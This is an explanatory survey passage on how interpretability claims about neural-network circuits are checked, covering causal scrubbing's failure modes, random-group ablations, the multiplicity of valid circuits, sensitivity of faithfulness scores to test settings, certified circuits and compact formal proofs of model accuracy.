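Redwood Research warned that causal scrubbing doesn't reject every false hypothesis. Some components, such as the negative name movers, make the right answer less likely. If a hypothesis leaves them out, scrubbing removes their harmful effect, which can offset performance lost elsewhere and make the hypothesis look better than it is. The test also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and it can't replace an activation if no other input in the dataset has the required property.

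*Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing* examines such failures in small artificial networks whose workings are known exactly. Causal scrubbing often did well on these networks. One network added four numbers in a fixed order, and the experimenters tested 24 hypotheses, each with a different order. The correct hypothesis had an error of 0, equivalent hypotheses had an error near 0, and the error grew as the proposed order differed more from the true one.

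But errors can cancel, which can hide a false hypothesis. In one example, the task is to say whether two bits differ, and the network just outputs the first bit. It is right on 00 and 10 and wrong on 01 and 11, so its average error is 0.5. Someone wrongly proposes that it outputs the second bit. Under that hypothesis the first bit is irrelevant, so causal scrubbing replaces it with a random one. The network's output is then random and still wrong half the time. Because the average error stays at 0.5, the false hypothesis gets a perfect score.

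A second example involves a network that does much better than chance. It adds up a list of numbers but always gives an answer that is 2 too high. The last number in each list is either 1 or −1, and a false hypothesis says that the network ignores it. Scrubbing swaps in the last number from another list. Half the time the two are the same, and the error is still 2. A quarter of the time −1 replaces 1, which cancels the network's own mistake and brings the error down to 0. In the remaining quarter, 1 replaces −1 and the error rises to 4. The average is

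½ × 2 + ¼ × 0 + ¼ × 4 = 2

This equals the original error, so the hypothesis passes again. Looking at each input separately would have exposed the problem, because the error was always 2 before scrubbing and varied between 0 and 4 afterwards. That check needs no extra runs, only a record of the individual results. Cancellation is more likely when the network performs poorly, because scrubbing then has more mistakes to correct by accident.

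Redwood Research proposed a more general remedy, which is to let an adversary make the hypothesis more specific in whatever way changes the score most. The adversary could, for example, add an important component that the researcher had left out. This would probably catch many false hypotheses, but checking would then require a person or program to search for the damaging additions.

Buck Shlegeris, one of the inventors of causal scrubbing, later called its score the most reasonable available measure of how much an explanation covers. He also said it had produced mediocre results for the IOI task and had helped to persuade the group to give up interpretability research. He doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model that wasn't a toy. He thought few others adopted the method because it was somewhat annoying to implement and made their explanations look bad.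 Another commenter replied that people had used it on small models with decent success, and that an earlier account of how a network does modular arithmetic had held up well. The obstacles in that exchange were the labour of setting up the test and a lack of enthusiasm for its results, and nobody complained about the amount of computation.

### Testing components in random groups

A researcher can also test many components together without a detailed hypothesis. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind did this to find out what their fast search might have missed. The search builds on attribution patching, which estimates each component's effect from the slope of the output with respect to that component's activation. Two forward passes and one backward pass (the calculation that produces the slopes) give estimates for every component on a pair of prompts. Ordinary patching needs a separate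 forward pass for each component, and Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, has 2.7 billion neuron activations on a 1,024-token prompt.

They then patch the highest-ranked components individually, which weeds out false alarms. A component that the estimate wrongly ranked low would stay hidden, so they also calculate a limit on how large a missed effect could be:

1. Set aside the top-ranked components, for example the first 1,024.
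2. In each run, put every remaining component into a random set with a small probability p, and patch the whole set at once.
3. For each component, take the average effect of the sets that contained it and subtract the average effect of the sets that didn't. The difference estimates that component's own effect.
4. Find the smallest effect size that a statistical test can rule out for every remaining component.

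Each run provides evidence about all the components, because each is either in the set or out of it. When Kramár and colleagues studied many prompt pairs together, calculating this limit took much less computing than patching the top 1,024 candidates on every pair. A universal claim can therefore take fairly little computing to check if it concerns only the effects of single components.

The method assumes that patching a set of components changes the output by about the sum of their separate effects. Backup components violate this assumption. If three components can each do the same job, each has a separate effect of zero, yet removing all three destroys the behaviour. The method could miss such a group and still give a limit close to zero, particularly because Kramár and colleagues patched only 1% or 3% of components at a time. Larger shares consistently worked less well for their purpose.

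Tests that ablate larger sets are much more likely to include a whole group. If each test ablates a random half of the components, the chance that it ablates all three members of a particular group is ½ × ½ × ½, or one in eight. The chance that n tests all miss the full group is (7/8)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at n = 23. So 23 tests have at least a 95% chance of ablating the whole group at least once, however many other components the network has. The next table gives the same calculation for groups of other sizes. Its last row is for the three name movers plus their eight backups.

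| Size of group | Chance that a random half contains it | Tests needed at 50% ablated | Tests needed at 3% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | 11 | About 3,300 |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | 23 | About 111,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 95 | About 123 million |
| 11 | 1 in 2,048 | 6,134 | About 1.7 × 10¹⁷ |

Covering all possible groups takes few more tests. GPT-2 small has 487,344 sets of three heads, and 121 tests that each ablate a random half of the heads are enough for a 95% chance that every set is ablated together at least once.

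These numbers assume that the rest of the model still works with half its components gone. If the behaviour fails in every test, the failures say nothing about backups. Suppose that it depends on 20 components with no backup. A random half spares all 20 only about once in a million tests. Removing fewer components helps, and the best share in this case is about 13%. The chance of hitting a group of three while sparing all 20 is then

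(3/23)³ × (20/23)²⁰ ≈ 0.000136

At this rate, the researcher needs about 22,000 tests for a 95% chance of one informative hit. That is far fewer than testing every set of three separately would take, but about a thousand times as many as 23.

She could first ablate each component alone, find the 20 that have no backup, and leave them in place during the random tests. But if she protects every component with a visible effect, she may also protect a partly backed-up one, such as a name mover, and then the tests will never trigger its backups. Random groups therefore greatly reduce the work of checking when the redundant components are interchangeable and the rest of the network is robust, but somebody still has to establish that the network meets those conditions.

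### Many circuits that pass the same tests

People often speak of "the" circuit for a behaviour, which implies there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the alternative circuits in networks so small that they could try nearly every candidate.

Their first network computed XOR, which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. It had two hidden layers of three neurons each, which gave it 18 connections, so there were at most 262,144 sets of connections to try. They ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that gave the right answer every time.

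They then looked for explanations of each circuit. An explanation assigned every neuron a logic gate, such as AND or OR, consistent with the neuron's activations and with the gates assigned to the neurons feeding it. The 85 circuits had 45,543 explanations in total, an average of 535.8 each.

Starting from an algorithm instead of a circuit did not produce a unique explanation. XOR can be written as many different formulas, including "one or the other, but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". Méloux and colleagues picked two candidate algorithms and used interchange interventions to test whether groups of neurons behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps. Both algorithms got perfect scores, and together they could be mapped onto the network in 159 different ways.

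As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the method that starts with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 for the one that starts with algorithms. These medians exclude networks for which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one explanation by the first method, and fewer than 2% did by the second. The counts from the first method are too low, because the larger networks had too many circuits to test them all, so the researchers skipped the densest.

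This is strong evidence that more than one circuit can pass a sufficiency test, at least in small networks, but weaker evidence that the explanations differ in any important way. The count of 85 includes every circuit that worked, not only the minimal ones, so some may differ by a single unnecessary connection. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same algorithm in different neurons, and they found that preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one.

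Networks this small also allow unusually many alternative explanations, because XOR has only four possible inputs and many different mechanisms give the same outputs on all four. When the researchers trained one network to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, but only up to four. Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the number of circuits but increased the number of explanations.

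Méloux and colleagues also studied a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 working circuits. Any working circuit in the earlier layers could continue into any of these, so the full network has either no working circuit of this kind or at least 3,209. Nobody has made a similar count for a language model. Méloux and colleagues accept that the problem might be smaller there, but they think anyone who believes so should explain why.

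They suggest that uniqueness may not always matter. Someone who wants to predict or control a model's behaviour can use any explanation that lets them do so reliably, and checking whether it does takes a limited number of experiments. For those who want a single explanation, they recommend stricter criteria, including a causal justification for every component left out. These criteria would eliminate many of the rival circuits, but they would again require showing that nothing outside the circuit matters, which takes many experiments.

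## How choices of ablation, prompts and metric multiply the checks

Asiaee needed 102 runs to certify that a 13-head IOI circuit recovers more than 90% of the logit difference. They all used one version of the test, which restored whole heads in a corrupted sentence and scored the output in one way. Another researcher could reasonably change any of these settings, and the circuit might then fail. A claim that has to hold under every reasonable version of the test therefore needs many checks, even if each takes little work.

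### The settings of a test

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) defined an ablation test by six choices: how finely to divide the model, whether to replace components, connections or whole paths, what value to substitute, at which tokens, whether to damage a clean run or repair a corrupted one, and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies, including the one on IOI, and found that no two had made the same six choices. A researcher also has to choose the comparison prompts, the metric and the pass mark.

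Replacing a component (a node) changes what every later component receives from it, while replacing a connection (an edge) changes what only one later component receives. Edge tests therefore check the route more strictly. Suppose a hypothesis says that head A matters only because head B uses its output. A node test that leaves A in place also leaves all of A's other connections working, so it can't establish whether the connection to B is the one that matters.

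The replacement value matters because an average or a value from another prompt keeps whatever the prompts have in common, while zero removes it. Miller and colleagues showed this in a tiny compiled transformer that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are x's. One of its connections carries only the position of each token, which is the same in every prompt. The connection looks unnecessary when its value is swapped for one from another prompt, because the position information stays intact, but it looks essential when the value is set to zero, because that information is lost.

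An earlier study tested three search methods that swapped values between prompts but scored them against the zero-ablation circuit, so they seemed to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the methods to work on edges and scored all three against the circuit needed when values are swapped. All three recovered it perfectly.

Comparison prompts can similarly hide part of a circuit. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a coding task in which both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so patching between them can't reveal the components that copy that name.

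The choice of metric can change the verdict on a circuit even when the runs are the same. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Averaging each set across prompts and then dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives (3 + 2)/(4 + 1), or 100%, a perfect match. Dividing on each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%, so the circuit overshoots the model.

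Whether a circuit passes also depends on the pass mark, since one that scores 87% passes at 80% but fails at 90%. The number of runs needed to tell whether it passes grows with the inverse square of the gap between its score and the mark. A one-sided mark can also let through a circuit that responds far too strongly or far too weakly.

### The IOI circuit under other tests

Wang and colleagues' figure of 87% came from replacing whole heads with averages at the token positions specified in their hypothesis. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit the same and varied the test. They got substantially higher scores when they replaced edges instead of nodes. Scores were lower when the replacement values came from individual sentences with three unrelated names instead of averages over such sentences, although this difference was statistically significant only when they replaced nodes. Ablating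 at every token position also lowered the scores.

Some versions gave scores above 100%, where the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, and some gave scores below 0%, where it favors the wrong name. The original hypothesis specified edges and token positions, so an edge test at those positions represents it best. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which suggests that the circuit leaves out something that normally weakens the preference for the right name.

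Smaller details also affected the scores. Scores were higher for sentences that name the subject first than for those that name it second, and they rose with the number of sentences used to compute the averages. Dividing before averaging also raised the scores substantially. Scores varied so much between prompts that a few reached tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the full model's logit difference is close to zero. Although the circuit was faithful on average, it was unfaithful on many individual prompts. Two other published circuits were similarly sensitive.

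This is strong evidence that a faithfulness score means little without its settings, but those settings need not be arbitrary. Miller and colleagues say that a circuit specified by its edges should be tested on edges, and one specified by token positions should be tested at those positions. The choice of replacement value depends on the question. Zero ablation suits a researcher who wants the circuit to include whatever makes the model predict that a name comes next, and averages suit one who takes that prediction for granted. But a hypothesis about IOI rarely determines how many sentences to average over.

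Scores from one setting also can't be converted to another with a fixed correction. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) compared a strict edge test with a looser one that keeps every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. For a set of shared connections in the paper's largest model, accuracy was 85 percentage points higher under the looser test. Switching to an edge test had raised the scores for IOI, but here it lowered them.

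### Thirty-six versions of one check

A modest set of options for IOI might look like this:

| Setting | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Components; connections | 2 |
| Replacement value | Zero; average; value from another prompt | 3 |
| Comparison prompts | Three unrelated names; the same names with roles swapped | 2 |
| Metric | Logit difference; accuracy; full output probabilities | 3 |

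That makes 2 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 36 settings. At 102 runs each, checking them all takes 3,672 runs. This is about 5% of the 72,000 patched runs in a single search step that sweeps GPT-2 small's heads over 500 prompts.

As few as 1,020 runs might be enough, because only ten of the 36 settings require different interventions. A researcher can calculate all three metrics from the same output, and zero ablation doesn't use comparison prompts.

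The total could also be much larger. A circuit that barely passes can take 1,545 runs to check instead of 102, and 36 such checks would take 55,620. Every further two-way choice doubles the total. Miller and colleagues list options for six choices, which make 384 combinations, or 2,304 with the two sets of prompts and three metrics above. At 102 runs each, those would take about 235,000 runs, more than three sweeps. Some combinations make no sense, but a checker who tried every defensible one could plausibly use as many runs as a searcher.

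The number of checks needed depends on the claim. Confirming that a circuit passes however you test it requires checking every setting. Confirming that it passes when averages replace the other heads requires only one check. One check is also enough when the purpose fixes the setting, for example if an engineer plans to delete every head outside the circuit and wants to know whether the model will still work.

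Testing a circuit under many settings can also raise the risk of error, depending on how the results are used. If the circuit must pass under all 36 settings, no correction for multiple tests is needed, just as none was needed for ruling out every pair of heads. But if a researcher tries all 36 and reports the best result, a circuit that should fail under every setting has about an 84% chance of passing at least one, assuming independent tests with a 5% chance of error each. The actual chance would be lower because tests that share runs tend to agree, but it would still be well above 5%.

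Changing the ablation method often doesn't change the result. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied models that had learned from examples to add one to every sum. Ablating certain heads made the models give ordinary sums, whether the replacement was zero, an average or a value specific to each prompt. Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models and six tasks in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* and reached the same conclusions with zeros as with averages.

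In other cases the second setting reverses the result. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) searched for circuits by replacing all activations outside the circuit with activations from corrupted prompts, then retested some of the circuits using average activations instead. On a task about Python documentation, circuits from two models scored 0.00 in the retest, while one from a third model scored 0.92. Results seemed more sensitive to the type of ablation when a larger share of connections was ablated, so a very small circuit probably needs more than one test.

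### Settings that change the search

These choices also affect which circuit a search returns. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, reran automated searches on altered data. They measured overlap as the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.561 when they resampled the original prompts with replacement, 0.790 with freshly generated datasets, and 0.799 with paraphrased prompts.

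Part of this variation comes from the model itself. The researchers measured the exact effect of each connection in GPT-2 small on individual prompts, and the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean. When they used a fast approximation of the effect, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. A search that ranks connections by these scores can easily change which connections near the cutoff it keeps.

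Changing the method had a larger effect. In a one-billion-parameter Llama model, two search configurations returned circuits of 10 and 28 connections for the Greater-Than task, with only three in common. Yet the circuits disagreed with the full model about equally often, on 20% and 19% of prompts. On IOI, all seven configurations returned circuits of at most 12 connections, and each circuit disagreed with the model on at least 69% of prompts. The low overlap there mostly shows that none of the circuits was a good explanation.

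In *Explanation Multiplicity*, Mahale (2026) varied seven settings at once for IOI in GPT-2 small, using only options from published software and papers. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how many components are involved. Two circuits chosen at random gave different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components, mainly in early layers, and the next most common to a few components, mainly in late layers.

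Much of that disagreement is about circuit size. In about 18% of pairs, one circuit has 10 connections and the other has 10,000, so they could hardly overlap or receive the same description. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement, the dominant layers still differed in 27.1% of pairs. Using the same metric reduced disagreement more than matching any other single setting, but only from 73.2% to 59.4%.

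Rerunning the search is a poor way to check a circuit because it takes as much work as discovery, and a different result doesn't refute the first. Li and Subramani found that two search methods' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, less than the 0.56 average for one method's circuits for two different tasks.

### Different circuits with the same function

If different-looking circuits do the same thing, a checker can ignore much of this variation. Bayat Makou and colleagues used a copying task to test whether they do. In the task, a model sees a sequence of words, then unrelated words, then the start of the sequence again, and has to continue it. The researchers kept the task the same but drew the words from four frequency bands, from rare to common, plus a mixed control. They searched three times in each condition on each of five models, which gave 75 circuits.

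Circuits from different bands had average overlaps between 0.37 and 0.76, depending on the model. Circuits from repeated searches within one band overlapped only slightly more, by 0.01 to 0.03. The connections that appeared in only one band's circuits were not specialised to that band. Adding them to a shared core improved accuracy on the other bands 81% to 97% as much as on their own band. In the four larger models, the connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between that core and the full circuits.

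The researchers also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue, and the same tests did detect different mechanisms in those models. This makes it less likely that the tests missed a difference in the copying task. For that task, the result is good evidence that a checker should check whether a circuit still works on new inputs, and needn't check whether a new search would pick the same connections.

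Mahale reached the opposite conclusion about IOI. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of prompts, barely more than expected by chance given each circuit's accuracy. Bayat Makou and colleagues mainly changed the inputs and kept the search settings fixed, while Mahale changed the search settings. The results are compatible if new data usually lead to an equivalent circuit and new settings often don't, though the tasks and models also differed.

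The evidence that the circuits are equivalent is limited. Bayat Makou and colleagues report that pairs of circuits in the larger models agreed on 78% to 93% of examples, but two unrelated circuits that are each right 90% of the time would agree on 82% by chance. Their transfer results are more convincing, but come mainly from tests that swap in values from corrupted prompts. When the tests used averages instead, the core shared by all five conditions stopped working in the three largest models.

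### Effects that belong to one intervention

Circuit hypotheses often include numbers for how much each part matters, and those numbers are especially sensitive to the settings. In *FlyHack*, Dhawan (2026) measured this sensitivity in a motion-detecting network whose wiring follows the fruit fly's visual system. The network has only 604 types of connection, so Dhawan could replace each one separately, record its true effect, and compare that with the estimate from attribution patching, the fast method that uses slopes.

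When the estimates and the experiments both replaced a connection's signal with its average on other movies, the rank correlation between them was 0.872. It fell to 0.126 when the estimates assumed replacement with zero but the experiments still used averages. The estimates still identified the most important connections fairly well, ranking a true top-20 connection above a random connection outside the top 20 with probability 0.970 when the interventions matched and 0.933 when they didn't. A claim that a connection is among the most important may therefore hold under a different intervention, but a claim about the size of its effect probably won't.

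The same network shows that a poorly chosen replacement value can make a circuit look sufficient when it isn't. In one version of the test, Dhawan replaced each removed signal with its average over the movie being tested, which still carried information about that movie. A search then found apparently sufficient circuits in 16 of 20 cases, with a median of 4.5 connections across all 20. Only three of the 16 circuits contained any path from a light-sensing cell to the output, so the other 13 couldn't have detected motion by themselves. When Dhawan replaced the removed signals with zeros instead, the same kind of search found no sufficient circuit of up to 60 connections in any of the ten models tested.

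A one-sided pass mark caused a similar problem. Six sets of cell types preserved the network's preference for particular directions of motion. When Dhawan also required the response strength to be between half and twice the original, only two of the six passed.

### Putting the settings into the claim

Those who think checking takes less work than discovery can reply that a well-stated hypothesis specifies its own test settings, which reduces the 36 checks to one. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) evaluates a circuit together with a stated rule for what to replace and where the replacement values come from. Asiaee likewise builds the interventions into the definition of the average score. *Circuit Condensation* similarly limits its claim by noting that its circuits needn't work when everything else is set to zero.

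This is logically correct, but the claim may now be too narrow to interest anyone, or too easy to satisfy. A random half of a layer's units passed Asiaee's test when the test swapped few activations, and circuits with no input passed in the fly network because the averages leaked information. Somebody still has to judge whether the named test is good, and repeating the test can't settle that.

Registering the settings before seeing any results stops a researcher from trying 36 versions and reporting the best, so the chance of a false pass stays at 5%. But two researchers could each register a sensible test and honestly reach opposite verdicts. Mahale suggests registering the whole range of defensible settings and reporting what share of them supports the most common conclusion. For IOI that share was 41%, while the most lenient standard in the study required 80%. Reporting the share is fairer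 than reporting a single score, but it requires running the many checks that registration seemed to avoid.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, try to remove one source of variation altogether. Their method deletes each example from the dataset with probability p, runs the search on what remains, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a component only if the evidence shows that the search would select it in more than a share t of such samples. The decision then provably stays the same after any r insertions, deletions or substitutions in the dataset, where

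r = log(1.5 − t) / log p, rounded down

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the values used were p = 0.95 and t = 0.90, which give log 0.6 / log 0.95 ≈ 9.96, so r is 9. The certified circuit kept 12.9% of the model's connections, while the circuit from the ordinary search kept 30%. Both circuits answered every test prompt correctly.

Reusing stored scores can make the 1,000 searches much faster. In an image classifier, repeating the search from scratch took 1,007 seconds, but storing and reusing each image's scores cut this to 2.4 seconds, about 2.4 times as long as a single search. This works when the search combines scores calculated separately for each example. A search that uses earlier results to decide what to test next would benefit less.

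The guarantee is useful but narrow. The IOI dataset had 100 prompts, so a guarantee for nine changes doesn't cover a fresh set of 100. Anani and colleagues also certified circuits for up to 59 changes with no measurable loss of accuracy, but each of those searches deleted 99% of the prompts and so used only one on average. The guarantee also covers only changes to the dataset, so a search with a misleading replacement value could return the same wrong circuit every time and still produce a valid certificate.

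### Inherited settings and new ones

How much work a checker has to do depends on whether she accepts the discoverer's settings. If she does, the discoverer has already written the prompts, chosen the replacement values and decided what counts as a pass. She runs the test on new examples, which may take a few hundred runs, to learn whether the result holds as stated. But if the settings were badly chosen, her result will have the same flaw.

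A checker who has to justify the settings anew must decide what the task includes, which prompts isolate it, what to replace and how closely the circuit must match the model. The discoverer faced the same questions, so the checker repeats that part of discovery, though not the search. Answering these questions takes mostly thought, but each defensible answer adds another test of the same circuit. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) retests fixed sets of attention heads by removal and by patching in two directions, which keeps the repetition small.

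A checker has to repeat the search as well only if she wants to know whether different settings would have led to a better circuit, and that takes far more computing. Bayat Makou and colleagues used about 736 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor) for their full extraction process, and they say this limited how many repetitions and thresholds they could try.

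## Claims about every input and the price of proof

A test covers only the inputs a researcher runs, however many settings she tries. Suppose a circuit agrees with its network on 1,000 random inputs out of 16.8 million possible ones. She can be 95% confident that it disagrees on fewer than 0.3% of them, but that still allows about 50,000 failures, and she can't tell from the test which inputs cause them. If the circuit agrees on 10,000 random inputs, the maximum number of failures at the same confidence level falls to about 5,000.

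A proof leaves no such chance of error. It can set a lower bound on an average, for example by showing that a network answers at least 95% of all possible inputs correctly, or show that a property holds for every input in a region. Checking that a circuit matches its network on every input is intractable in the worst case, but particular networks may allow shortcuts.

### What a proof about a network contains

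Running a network on every possible input proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof anyone would need. At the other extreme, proving that the accuracy is at least zero takes no computation. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for useful proofs between these extremes.

Each proof by Gross and colleagues combines a program that reads a network's weights and returns a number with a mathematical argument that, for any network of the same design, this number is never higher than the network's true accuracy. The argument only has to be made once, but the program has to run again for each network, so they measure a proof's length by the number of operations the program performs.

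The program can also take an explanation of the network as an input, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls this form of the program a verifier. If the verifier is valid, a wrong explanation may make the result uselessly low but never too high, so a checker can accept an explanation from anybody.

### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random start, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each network has one layer with a single attention head and no MLP. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, few enough to test them all, and the average accuracy was 0.9992.

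They studied one of the networks closely. Its attention head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. Across the 151 networks, raising a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. If the largest number is 52 and the next is 40, the 52 gets almost three million times as much attention as the 40. If the next is 51, the 52 gets only about 3.4 times as much, so near-ties are harder. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

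The researchers then wrote 102 proof strategies, which used different amounts of this explanation. The table shows four of them, with bounds averaged over the 151 networks.

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Use part of the mechanism | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Use more of the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.702 |
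| The same, with a cruder way of adding up effects | 2²¹ | 0.349 |

Knowing part of the mechanism made the proof about four million times shorter and lowered the bound by less than five percentage points. Making the proof another sixteen times shorter lowered the bound by another 25 points.

### How the mechanism shortens the proof

The savings come from showing that many inputs don't need separate treatment.

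1. The head's output is a weighted mixture of what it copies from each number. If the network gets certain simpler sequences right, it must therefore also get their mixtures right. For 17, 40, 52, 23, the simpler sequences keep the largest number (52) and the last (23), and fill the other places with at most one further value, either 17 or 40. The number of combinations to consider falls from 64⁴ to at most about 64³, or 262,144.
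2. Because order hardly matters, the program assumes the least favourable order instead of trying each one. These two steps give the proof with 2²⁵ operations.
3. Numbers far below the largest get so little attention that it hardly matters which ones they are. The program treats them as a group and assumes the most harmful member, which leaves on the order of 64², or 4,096, combinations.
4. The last number also affects the output directly, without passing through the head. The program works out the most harm this could do to each answer once, instead of repeating the calculation for every pair of last and largest numbers.

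Gross and colleagues compare this with an ablation that replaces the unexplained part of the network with whatever value would hurt performance most. Assuming this worst case makes the result hold for every input, but it can also make the result far too pessimistic.

### Why small errors produce weak bounds

The worst cases for different parts of a network may not be able to occur on the same input. Suppose two parts add to the right answer's score, and both depend on the same number. When the number is small, the first part adds 10 and the second adds 0, and when it is large, the amounts are swapped. The total is always 10. A program that finds each part's minimum separately and adds them gets 0, because it treats the number as large for the first part and small for the second.

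Gross and colleagues reduced this problem by moving the predictable part of one effect into the other before taking the minimum. In the example, the first part becomes 10 in both cases and nothing is left in the second, so the bound is the correct 10. This change alone explains the difference between 0.349 and 0.702 in the table. Another proof used a simplified version of the direct route from the last number to the output. With a standard bound on the leftover error, it guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0000034, while a better bound on the same error gave 0.633. A low guarantee can therefore result from a weak proof even when the explanation is good.

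Errors also grow as they pass from one step of a calculation to the next. The attention scores in these networks come from multiplying four matrices (tables of numbers). Simplifying the final product causes only a small error. Simplifying each matrix first also causes small errors, but the calculation then has to allow for the worst way they could combine. The resulting limit on the error is orders of magnitude larger than the true error, which makes the accuracy bound useless.

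*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) gives a formula for how this happens across layers:

error bound after a layer = K × error bound before it + new error in this layer

Here K is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. If K is 2 and each layer adds an error of 0.01, the bound after 12 layers is 0.01 × (2¹² − 1), or about 41. The real error might stay near 0.01, because random errors often cancel. But a proof has to include a reason why the errors cancel, and Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks no short reason exists.

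### Proofs for other networks

The four-number networks have no MLP layers, which are harder to summarise. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, studied a transformer that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by 59. They found that its 512 MLP neurons together approximate the area under a curve, with each neuron acting like a thin rectangle. To bound the error, they assumed the worst case, in which the curve moves away from the top of each rectangle at its maximum slope.

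The proof takes time proportional to the size of the MLP and doesn't require running it on every pair of numbers. The proved limit on the relative error was between 0.48 and 0.70, depending on the part of the calculation, while the actual error was between 0.03 and 0.05. The limit is still informative because it is below 1. Yip and colleagues attribute the gap to their incomplete understanding of how errors in neighbouring rectangles offset one another.

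*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) uses proofs to choose between explanations. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. There are 120 rearrangements, so each network has 14,400 possible inputs. The verifier builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Because of symmetry, one forward pass through this network is enough to find the margin between the correct answer's score and the next highest. The verifier then calculates how far the real network's scores could differ from the ideal ones, and counts an input as correct only if the margin is larger than that difference.

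Using the new explanation, Wu and colleagues proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks. An earlier explanation of the same task yielded no guarantee for any of them, although interventions had seemed to support it. When they repeated those interventions on a network that the earlier explanation could not fit, the results still seemed to support it. Failed proofs of their own explanation also led them to many networks that worked differently from the one it described. But they caution that a weak bound isn't strong evidence against an explanation, since the proof may rest on needlessly pessimistic assumptions.

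Trying every input took 2.20 seconds per network and the proof took 0.75, so the explanation saved less than two and a half minutes over all 100 networks. That saving alone would not justify the research. The advantage should grow with the size of the task, because trying every input takes time proportional to the cube of the number of rearrangements, while the proof takes time proportional to the square of that number.

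People wrote each of these proofs by hand for a particular design and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* outlines a more automatic method that uses a crosscoder, an auxiliary network trained to describe activations in many layers with a single list of features. In principle, one procedure could turn any crosscoder into a proof about the model it describes. The experiments used small language models, mainly one with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories. The procedure gave informative bounds within single MLP layers, but the errors were too large to guarantee anything about the whole model.

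Verification of larger language models has reached a similar point. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) studied sparse replacement networks, which researchers use as readable substitutes for parts of a model. For each layer, they proved a bound on how far the substitute's output could differ from the original's when the input varies within a region built from paraphrases. Training a GPT-2 substitute to tighten this bound reduced the bound by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 strongest features on a sentence provably stayed among the strongest throughout the region. Ladner and Althoff attribute this partly to GPT-2, which changed its predicted next token for 21% of paraphrases that replaced one word with a synonym. They could not yet combine the guarantees for separate layers into one for the whole model.

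### Circuits that provably agree with the network

A proof can also be part of the search for a circuit. Hadad, Katz and Bassan did this for image classifiers in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, with three kinds of guarantee.

The first covers a region of inputs, made up of every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount. For every image in the region, the circuit's scores must stay within a set distance of the full network's. To prove this, the researchers join the network and the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, then use a formal verifier to check whether any image in the region makes the two outputs differ by more than that distance.

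The second covers a range of replacement values for the activations outside the circuit. The circuit must agree with the full network for every value those activations could take on a region of inputs. One proof therefore covers infinitely many replacement values, but only within the chosen range.

The third guarantee is minimality, which they divide into four strengths. Their example is a network with two yes-or-no inputs, x₁ and x₂, and six components. Component 1 copies x₂, components 2 and 3 copy x₁, components 4 and 5 each compute the XOR of the two inputs, and component 6 always gives 0. The network's output is the XOR of all six, which always equals x₂.

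| Components kept | Strength of minimality | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | Quasi-minimal | Dropping one particular component, such as 1 |
| 1, 2, 3 | Locally minimal | Dropping any single component |
| 2, 4 | Subset-minimal | Dropping any combination of components |
| 1 | Cardinally minimal | Any smaller circuit anywhere in the network |

The second row shows why single removals can mislead. Removing any one of components 1, 2 and 3 breaks the circuit, but removing both 2 and 3 leaves component 1, which works on its own.

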